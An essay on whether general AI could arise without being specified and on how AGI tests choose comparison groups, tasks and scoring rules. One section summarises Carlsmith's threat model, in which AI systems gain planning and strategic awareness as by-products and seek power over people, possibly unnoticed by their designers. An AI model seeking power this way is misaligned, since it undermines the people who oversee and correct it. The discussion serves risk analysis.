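Evolution has produced general intelligence at least once without anyone specifying it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more surviving offspring, and it produced animals that can do algebra even though it never selected for algebra. This counts against the idea that somebody must first say what intelligence is, but it does not show that intelligence can arise without feedback, because selection was at work in every generation.

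The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence, people can too, probably before long. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) reject this in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*. They point out that evolution had no plan, only every organism's drive to survive and reproduce, and that almost everything in it happened by chance. They argue that people don't know how to engineer that drive, or how to imitate evolutionary pressure outside artificial settings such as a Petri dish. Even if people could emulate evolution, they add, it would be easier to emulate intelligent life directly because it is less complex.

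Evolution's lack of a plan is a point in favour of unspecified intelligence, because evolution produced intelligence without aiming for it. The claim about complexity is also doubtful. Re-creating the history of life would be harder than building one mind, but a developer needs to borrow only the method, which is to vary, test and keep what works. Lehman and Stanley evolved walking robots without emulating any animal.

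A better objection is that we can't infer much about the odds from one success. Evolution had a planet and billions of years, and of its millions of species only humans can do algebra. Any creature able to ask the question would also find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, however rarely that happens elsewhere. Evolution therefore shows that general intelligence can arise without being specified, but not how likely that is or how long it would take.

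### Predicting the next word

Language models are a closer test, because their basic training objective doesn't refer to general ability. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average loss over a vast amount of text.

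A model can lower its loss a lot by learning grammar and stock phrases, but predicting some tokens well takes knowledge or reasoning. Suppose a story says that six friends split a 48-euro bill equally, then states how much each paid. A model that can predict only that a number comes next spreads its probability over many numbers. A model that can divide puts most of it on 8 and has a lower loss. Knowledge of chemistry, geography or what an angry person is likely to say helps with other passages. The training objective doesn't specify any of these abilities, but each one lowers the loss slightly.

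Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, has suggested that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity, as Musser reported in September 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had argued in 2023, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the models of the time had achieved the most important parts of AGI, citing their ability to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do.

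Agüera y Arcas goes further in his 2025 book *What is Intelligence?*. According to the Poggio Lab at MIT, which summarises the book in introducing an interview with him, it argues that intelligence is prediction, from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. If so, next-word prediction would be a form of intelligence and not just a proxy for it, and developers training models to do it would already have been optimising for intelligence.

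Human cognition doesn't fit the idea of language as a gateway very well. Musser notes that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are different because their linguistic and reasoning abilities don't separate cleanly. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel has used Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, and finds that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Bach's objection is about how efficiently the models learn and Goertzel's is about how good they are, so neither is a reason to deny that a single narrow objective has produced a wide range of abilities.

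In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset from which a next-token predictor will learn to approximate it. This holds even for a linear predictor, which is far simpler than a modern language model and scores each candidate token by adding up weights for the tokens before it. So if some efficient program would count as an AGI, a next-token predictor could in principle learn to do what it does.

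The proof works because the data include the intermediate steps of the calculation. One example is a row of 40 switches and a lamp that lights when an odd number of switches in some hidden group are up. There are about a trillion possible groups. If a learner sees only the switches and the lamp, common training methods need a number of steps that roughly doubles with each extra switch. Adding partial tallies to the training text makes the problem easy, and the number of tallies needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of switches. Malach also trained a fairly simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers from text that spelled out each step. The network got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4.

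But the theorem leaves open where the data would come from. In the proof, they come from a model that simulates the target program, so somebody would already need an AGI to produce the data for one. The sequences of steps could also be impractically long. Human writing contains some intermediate steps, such as those in worked proofs and arguments, but leaves out much of the writers' thinking. The theorem doesn't settle whether too much is missing.

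### Whether new abilities appear suddenly

If a narrow objective can produce abilities that nobody specified, it matters whether anyone can predict them. Researchers have debated this under the name "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some use the term for a sudden jump in accuracy as models grow, while others use it for an ability that nobody explicitly trained a model to have. Most of the dispute is about the sudden jumps.

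In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of examples from the GPT-3 generation of models. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but the version with 13 billion parameters did sharply better. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. Someone who had seen only the small models would have had no reason to expect these improvements.

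Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. A test that gives credit only for the whole answer then produces these scores:

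| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily down the middle column, but in the last column it seems unable to add until quite late and then improves quickly. A small test exaggerates this, because with 100 questions, a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero about nine times in ten.

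Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 family. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, instead of whether it matched exactly, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two all-or-nothing scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the reported emergent abilities. They also created apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a suitable score.

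Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought this was an incomplete explanation of the jumps, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. But a multiple-choice score can still fail to show progress, because it doesn't change as the probability of the right option rises until that option becomes the most likely.

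Later work indicates that neither side was entirely right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes research by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their training loss instead of their size. Some abilities appeared only once the loss fell below a certain point, and the jump in performance remained even with continuous scores.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that luck explains many of the jumps. Researchers usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes they fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that did badly. The share of successful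 models rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a run landed in the better group. The two groups also appeared under a continuous measure of error. Some models succeeded at sizes where most failed, so a single failed run is poor evidence that models of that size can't learn something.

Averages can also hide jumps. If the children in a class each learn to swim suddenly, but in different weeks, the average distance they swim rises smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found a similar effect in the loss curve, where averaging over all text hides many abrupt gains on particular kinds of text.

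*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), concludes that the choice of score explains some of the jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores and inside models during a single training run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts disagree about how predictable the jumps are, and nobody can yet say whether new methods will improve the forecasts. In one method that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers train small models further on a task and measure how much earlier the ability then appears. From this, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have it.

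One way to test a claim that a model has suddenly acquired an ability is to see whether the jump still appears under a different scoring method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends trying other prompts and other parts of the test, and looking for a mechanism inside the model that would explain the change.

None of this settles whether AGI could arise without being specified, because an ability can grow smoothly without anyone having specified it. GPT-3's training had no explicit objective for adding numbers, whether it learned to add gradually or all at once. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a particular ability, someone using a better metric could have seen it coming, but only if they had thought to measure it.

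### Selecting by benchmark scores

Developers may train a model to predict the next word, but they also compare models on benchmarks and keep the designs that do well. This means they are selecting for something broader than next-word prediction.

A benchmark can reveal a weakness and later show that it is gone without showing how to fix it, as in an episode that Wei and colleagues recount. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the model's design, or even next-word prediction itself, was the problem, and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did clearly better than chance without the major changes they had suggested.

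Developers can also select abilities that arise by chance. Zhao and colleagues took a small language model, reset its final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version on news articles mixed with some MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some versions scored close to zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25%, the level expected from guessing, or higher. A developer who kept the best version would have an ability that the training recipe produced only some of the time.

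Whether this counts as AGI arising by accident depends on what the third premise means by pursuing it. If pursuit includes improving models on many partial measures, then developers are pursuing AGI and the premise may well be true. But then the argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because they are doing so without having specified AGI. If only the pursuit of a specified AGI counts, the premise has to explain why models have already become so much broader without a specification. The defender could say that the remaining gaps, such as the models' weakness at learning from experience, will not close in the same way. That is possible, but it is a prediction about particular abilities and needs evidence of its own. (Nor do high scores always mean real ability, since developers can train for the test.)

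### The argument that machine intelligence is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, think that none of these routes can lead to AGI. They define it as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or copes about as well as people do with the problems of the world around them. Their argument is roughly this:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
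2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. So AGI is impossible.

They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They mean that mathematics rules it out, not that it is too hard for today's technology.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system as one that keeps changing in ways no fixed model can capture. The quantities that describe it change, as when a child learns to swim. Its behaviour depends on the surroundings and doesn't settle into stable frequencies, however long one watches. Conversations are like this too. Landgrebe and Smith concluded in 2021 that recorded conversations can never be a representative sample to train on, so a machine trained on them will eventually fail in a way that no person would. They called a machine that responds spontaneously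 over a longer conversation, as people do, "unreachable". They also wrote that trained models "do not generalise" to cases that are rare or absent in their training data.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, also at Buffalo, replied in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes an epistemic "cannot", meaning that nobody currently knows how to do something, from a logical one, meaning that nobody ever could. Alan Turing proved a logical "cannot" when he showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. Landgrebe and Smith say that modelling the brain would take a greater revolution than the invention of calculus, and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it impossible. Rapaport responds that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and that physicists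 can be wrong about the future of mathematics. He also quotes the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on, which describes these systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI doesn't need a perfect model, since people act on incomplete knowledge too. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, not mathematically certain to avoid accidents, and people also miss puns and respond badly in emergencies. He adds that a machine could get the same results as a brain without working the same way. This challenges the first step of the argument, which is probably its weakest, since language models have become useful without emulating anyone's brain.

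Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in their second edition, and a description of the book says the argument already applies to models like ChatGPT. The evidence since then has gone against them on conversation, as people now hold long, spontaneous conversations with language models on almost any subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models outperform experts with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. In a *Nature* commentary described in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that some current systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

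Landgrebe and Smith's argument has a problem even if one rejects that last claim. They used general principles about complex systems to conclude that machines would fail at conversation. If machines can converse, either those principles are wrong or they rule out only perfect performance, which people also don't achieve.

Their argument about bodies is stronger. Their 2021 paper requires an intelligent machine to sense and move in an open environment, as an ant does, and a chatbot's conversation isn't evidence of whether a machine could do that. But their case against such machines rests on the same reasoning about complex systems and unrepresentative data that failed for conversation, which is a reason to doubt it here too. In 2024 Rapaport thought that language models only simulated understanding, and he expected AGI to need older, logic-based methods as well.

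### Planning as a by-product

Whether abilities can arise without being specified matters most when they are dangerous. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) focuses on two such abilities. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is reasonably accurate about what the system could achieve by gaining power over people and its environment. A system with both, along with advanced skills and objectives its developers didn't intend, might seek power because power helps with almost any objective.

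Carlsmith suggests that these abilities could arise even if nobody wants them. Consider a model whose only task is to predict text. It can better predict how a negotiation continues if it works out what each side is planning. At this point it may only be describing other people's plans. But a sufficiently sophisticated predictor might also benefit from planning its own work, for instance by deciding which lines of reasoning to follow, and training could strengthen this planning because it lowers the loss. He adds that the designers might not be able to tell whether this had happened. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for a comparison with evolution, where selection for reproduction was intense enough to produce animals that make explicit plans.

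There are other ways AGI could arise without being specified. A system could infer something strategically important from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it. Several systems could also together behave like a planner, although nobody designed any of them to be one.

Carlsmith expects planning systems more because they are useful, which gives people a reason to build them on purpose, than because they might arise as by-products. He also warns that predictions of the form "people use this ability for the task, so a machine will need it too" have a poor record. Since 2021, companies have begun to deliberately train and sell models as agents that carry out long tasks, which supports his emphasis. Strategic awareness is a better example of a possible by-product because, as Carlsmith notes, training on large amounts of internet text is a bad way to keep a system from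 learning about its own situation.

Benchmarks may miss an ability that nobody thought of, because people write tests for the abilities they want or already fear. Even when there is a test, its scoring can delay the warning. If a dangerous task takes ten steps and the test records only complete success, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time will almost always fail. At 90%, it will succeed about a third of the time. Developers who scored each step separately would see the improvement much earlier.

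Looking inside the model can also give a warning. Barez and colleagues report that in small networks that learn a kind of arithmetic, performance on new problems can stay near chance for a long time and then rise sharply, while the part of the network that solves them grows gradually throughout. A developer who knew what to look for could see the ability forming before it affected any score. So far, though, researchers have nearly always found such signs by examining saved copies of a model after they knew what it had learned.

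## Turning "everything humans can do" into a test

Even if AGI can arise before anyone has specified it, people who want to know whether it has arrived need a test, and "everything humans can do" is too vague to be one. A test designer must decide which humans to compare a system with, which tasks to set, what tools and time to allow, how to sample the tasks, how to combine the results, and what result counts as success. The same system can pass or fail depending on these decisions. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the decisions aren't purely technical, because calling behaviour intelligent partly expresses approval of it, so whoever defines AGI also decides which abilities are worth having.

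### Which humans

The least demanding choice is a typical adult. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes most of them is presumably wrong. But a typical adult is an odd standard for specialised tasks. Most of the world's adults can't play chess, speak Portuguese or keep a company's accounts, so a system that can't do these things either already matches them. A test designer could instead use the median adult after, say, a month of training.

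Levels of AGI, the scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, compares AI systems with skilled adults. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes it, a general system is "Competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everybody.

The word "skilled" makes a large difference. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 adults play chess seriously and can beat the other 950. A program that beats 500 of the 1,000 is at the median for adults but loses to every serious player. To reach the median for serious players, it has to beat 975. A program that beats 990 is at the 99th percentile of adults but only at the 80th percentile of serious players.

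The case for a higher standard is that most of what people hope for or fear from AGI, such as new medicines or new weapons, comes from people with unusual abilities. A system as capable as a typical adult might change much less than people expect from AGI. The highest standard is humanity as a whole, which means matching the best person at every task. Nobody has ever combined the abilities of a great composer, a brain surgeon and a leading mathematician, and many people would call a machine that did so superintelligent.

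A milder proposal counts a system as AGI if it can replace people in more than half of all jobs. Critics object that no single person can do most human jobs, so every person would fail this test of human-level ability. They are right if the test counts occupations, but some people could pass if it counts workers. Imagine a town with 100 occupations, where the ten quickest to learn, such as cashier and packer, employ 60% of the workers. With a few weeks of training for each, an adaptable person might be able to do the work of 60% of the town's workers, but this would cover only 10% of its occupations. A defender could accept that people would fail and say that the test is about the effect on employment, since one machine can replace many different people. But then it doesn't test whether the machine is as general as a person.

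### Which tasks

*Levels of AGI* does not require a system to perform physical tasks to qualify as general, though according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), physical abilities make a system more general on this scale. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the exclusion mysterious, because physical tasks are no harder to specify than mental ones. Checking whether a robot has made coffee in a stranger's kitchen is at least as easy as grading an essay. They regard the preference for mental tasks as a value judgement that also influences what developers build.

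*A Definition of AGI* leaves out physical tasks because it aims to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. This has some appeal, since a person who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent. But the two are hard to separate. Much of the difficulty of tying a shoelace is in controlling the fingers, which the brain does. Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), counts the control of a body or robot as a cognitive ability. A system that could do any desk job but had never controlled a body could therefore be an AGI by one definition and fall short by another.

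Some definitions include only economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that this treats other work, such as looking after one's own children, as less valuable.

### Tools and time

Burnell and colleagues discuss whether to test a model alone or with its harness, the software around it that provides memory, tools and instructions. They compare the harness to a calculator, which few people would say makes its owner more intelligent. But they prefer to test the whole system, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and a result for the model alone would not show how the product performs in use. They admit that this causes difficulties. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures only the ability to search if the system looks the events up on the internet. They say that the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

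The harness can greatly affect a model's score. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with a standard harness. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests.

*A Definition of AGI* is more critical of such aids and calls some of them "capability contortions". Examples include giving a model an enormous amount of text because it can't form long-term memories, and having it search for facts that it can't reliably recall. The paper warns that these workarounds make a system look more general than it is, and that the first requires too much computation on tasks that need weeks of accumulated knowledge. However, a performance measure is supposed to ignore how a system gets its results. Someone with a poor memory who keeps a good diary still gets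 to appointments. A designer can find out whether a workaround fails on long tasks by including long tasks in the test, without deciding which aids are legitimate.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Burnell and colleagues note that a system that fixes a software bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They would measure speed separately from cognitive ability because speed also depends on hardware and networks, whereas *A Definition of AGI* includes speed in its total. Giving people and machines the same amount of time isn't obviously fair, because a program could attempt a problem hundreds of times in an hour. Giving them the same budget would also be reasonable, but might produce a different winner.

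### Choosing a sample of everything

Even after a designer has decided which kinds of task count, a test can include only some of those tasks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite dataset can represent everything. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the monster Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. After visiting rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, he opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

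Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks for "general" vision and language understanding rely on an arbitrary choice of tasks. They set AGI aside, but their argument applies even more to it because AGI is a broader claim. GLUE's creators started this language benchmark with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some because of licences or awkward file formats. ImageNet's categories include individual dog breeds and "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

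Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for specific tasks in a stated context and study broader abilities by other means, such as searching for failures and analysing a system's errors. They don't think a larger general benchmark would help.

The main problem with sampling human tasks is that nobody has a list of them to draw from. Sample size is a smaller problem. A pollster with a list of a hundred million voters can estimate their views to within about three percentage points by asking 1,000 of them, chosen at random. Anyone who made a list of human tasks would have to decide how likely each task should be to come up. If that depended on how often people do it, the test would consist largely of walking, chewing and small talk. If every kind of task had an equal chance, the result would depend on how finely the designer had divided up the kinds. Random samples also miss rare tasks.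 If one task in 10,000 involves a certain type of emergency, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not including it.

Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a benchmark can't prove a system can do everything, but a broad test can still show that a system falls short. A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation, as people can, doesn't match them at everything, even if the rest of the test is arbitrary.

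The choice is less arbitrary if designers start from a theory of the abilities that many tasks draw on, and test each ability with varied tasks. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, prefers such batteries of tests to single tasks like making coffee or founding a company. A battery produces a number, so it can show small improvements, and designers can keep the tasks secret so that a system has to deal with something new. McPherson judged batteries better on all twelve criteria he considered, including validity. Psychologists have shown that test batteries predict what people can do elsewhere, but that doesn't show they do the same for machines.

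### Combining the scores

Suppose a test scores ten abilities from 0 to 100, and a system gets 90 on nine of them and 0 on the last. The arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes it 0. The minimum score is also 0. If the pass mark is 80, the system passes by the arithmetic mean but fails by the other two measures.

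These are all members of one family, the power means. For scores s₁ to sₙ:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The choice can reverse the order of two systems:

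| Scores on ten abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90, one at 0 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 10 |
| All ten at 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system with nine scores of 90 and one of 10 ranks above the even system by the arithmetic and geometric means, but below it by the harmonic mean and the minimum. The appropriate rule depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system with no long-term memory may be excellent at answering separate questions but useless in a job where it has to learn about its clients over several months.

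*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes scoring a system by its worst result in each family of abilities, such as reasoning or memory, and requiring that score to reach a set threshold in every family. This prevents high scores from hiding a failure, but a good system can also fail because of one badly designed test.

Averages are also misleading because they treat a gain of five points as equally valuable on different tasks. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, while someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat might want 99%.

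A single number would lose little information if all of a system's scores rose and fell together. In people they do to some extent, with one common factor typically accounting for 40% to 60% of the differences in test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found an even stronger pattern in 19 language models, where one factor accounted for 90% of the differences on five benchmarks. The pattern seems to have weakened, though. On a set of four benchmarks, the share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for four models released from September 2024, when models trained for reasoning arrived. Krakauer warns that these samples are too small for firm conclusions.

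The high share also doesn't prove that the models have a single underlying ability. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so scores on different tests rise together, just as height and vocabulary rise together in children. And this method can't detect an ability that every model lacks, because if they all score zero on it, their scores don't differ.

### Where to set the bar

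Most people would fail a test that required a system to reach the human median on every ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to go together, but if the scores follow bell curves and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion is still only one in eleven. A system that met this standard would have a more even set of abilities than most people.

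Other standards don't require a system to succeed at every task. AGI Society reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality. This is closer to how we judge people, but a system could meet that standard and still fail at the two tasks that matter most for a particular use.

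The designer also has to decide how reliably a machine must succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, in groups of four similar questions. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. When a model had to get every variant in a group right on every repeat, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%. With a pass mark of 95%, all five would pass under the first scoring method and none under the second. People make careless mistakes too, so a designer who requires this consistency from machines should find out how consistent people are.

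### Ten abilities from intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* makes all of these choices and produces a numerical score. It defines an AGI as having at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by studying which test scores rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and almost all the major individual intelligence tests now follow it. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd considers such a list better than the vaguer "wide range" of tasks in *Levels of AGI*.

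The paper's ten domains are worth ten points each:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
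| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
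| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, losing two points on induction and one on adaptation. The total score is the sum over all ten domains, which equals the arithmetic mean of their percentages.

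Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Some sample questions in that domain require the system to name a person it met yesterday or give the ending of a story it read the day before.

The paper describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions. People grade a system by hand and can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but the paper notes that different graders may give different scores. The test is therefore not quite the objective measure the argument's second premise requires.

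The weights are also a matter of judgement. The team weighted the domains equally to favour breadth and says other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. If those three domains made up half of the total instead of 30%, its score would rise from 57% to 68%.

A deeper worry is that the theory describes how abilities vary among people. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, so testers can infer a lot about a person from a few results. That inference fails for GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. The paper partly avoids this problem by testing the narrow abilities separately, but machines may also lack abilities that human tests leave out because everybody has them.

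Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strong abilities hide missing ones. Fourati's alternative averages the power means for every p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24% and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The 58% is one point above the current figure for GPT-5.

The new score also has weaknesses. When p is 0 or less, a single zero makes the power mean zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on its size. With GPT-5's current scores, the geometric mean is about 15% if the zero is replaced with a ten-thousandth of a percent, and about 39% if it is replaced with one percent. The score also rises too much after small improvements. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise by three points to 60%, but its geometric mean, calculated without replacing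 the zero, would rise from 0 to 54%. Fourati argues that 24% fits better with GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. But there is no particular reason why general ability should equal the score on one set of puzzles.

*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that a high total can hide a serious gap. It warns that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and it recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total. In August 2026, the paper's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of a 2025 model and doesn't reflect the current state of AI.

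### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticize earlier measures, including the one in *A Definition of AGI*, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. A well-educated adult who had forgotten calculus or had no ear for music would presumably score below 100% on that paper's scale, but nobody can say how far below without testing such adults. Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and machines on the same tasks.

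One framework divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning and holding back an unhelpful response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones at once.

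The procedure has three steps:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, developers should not have access to them beforehand, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults. The sample should represent the population in its demographics, except that everyone in it has at least finished upper secondary school.
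3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms, and estimate how uncertain this is.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything, although Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. In effect they judge generality by the weakest faculty, so a system with one terrible result would rate poorly even if its other nine were excellent.

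The framework builds on Levels of AGI, and Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris worked on both. The older scale separated how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are, and it rated AlphaGo a "Virtuoso" in the single domain of Go. But it had only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this and proposed five grades, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied they are. The framework's ten-part profile gives more detail than either, and it supplies the list of abilities and the human comparison group that the older scale lacked.

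The two DeepMind papers compare AI systems with different groups of people. Levels of AGI uses skilled adults, while the new framework uses a broad sample of people who finished school. As with the chess players, a system could be at the 99th percentile of the broad sample on a specialised task and still be worse than many specialists. The meaning of "99th percentile" in a claim about AGI therefore depends on the comparison group.

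So far this is only a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the better tests are public, so models may have seen the answers. They also accept that researchers have yet to show how a low score on each faculty affects real work.

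### Whether people are general at all

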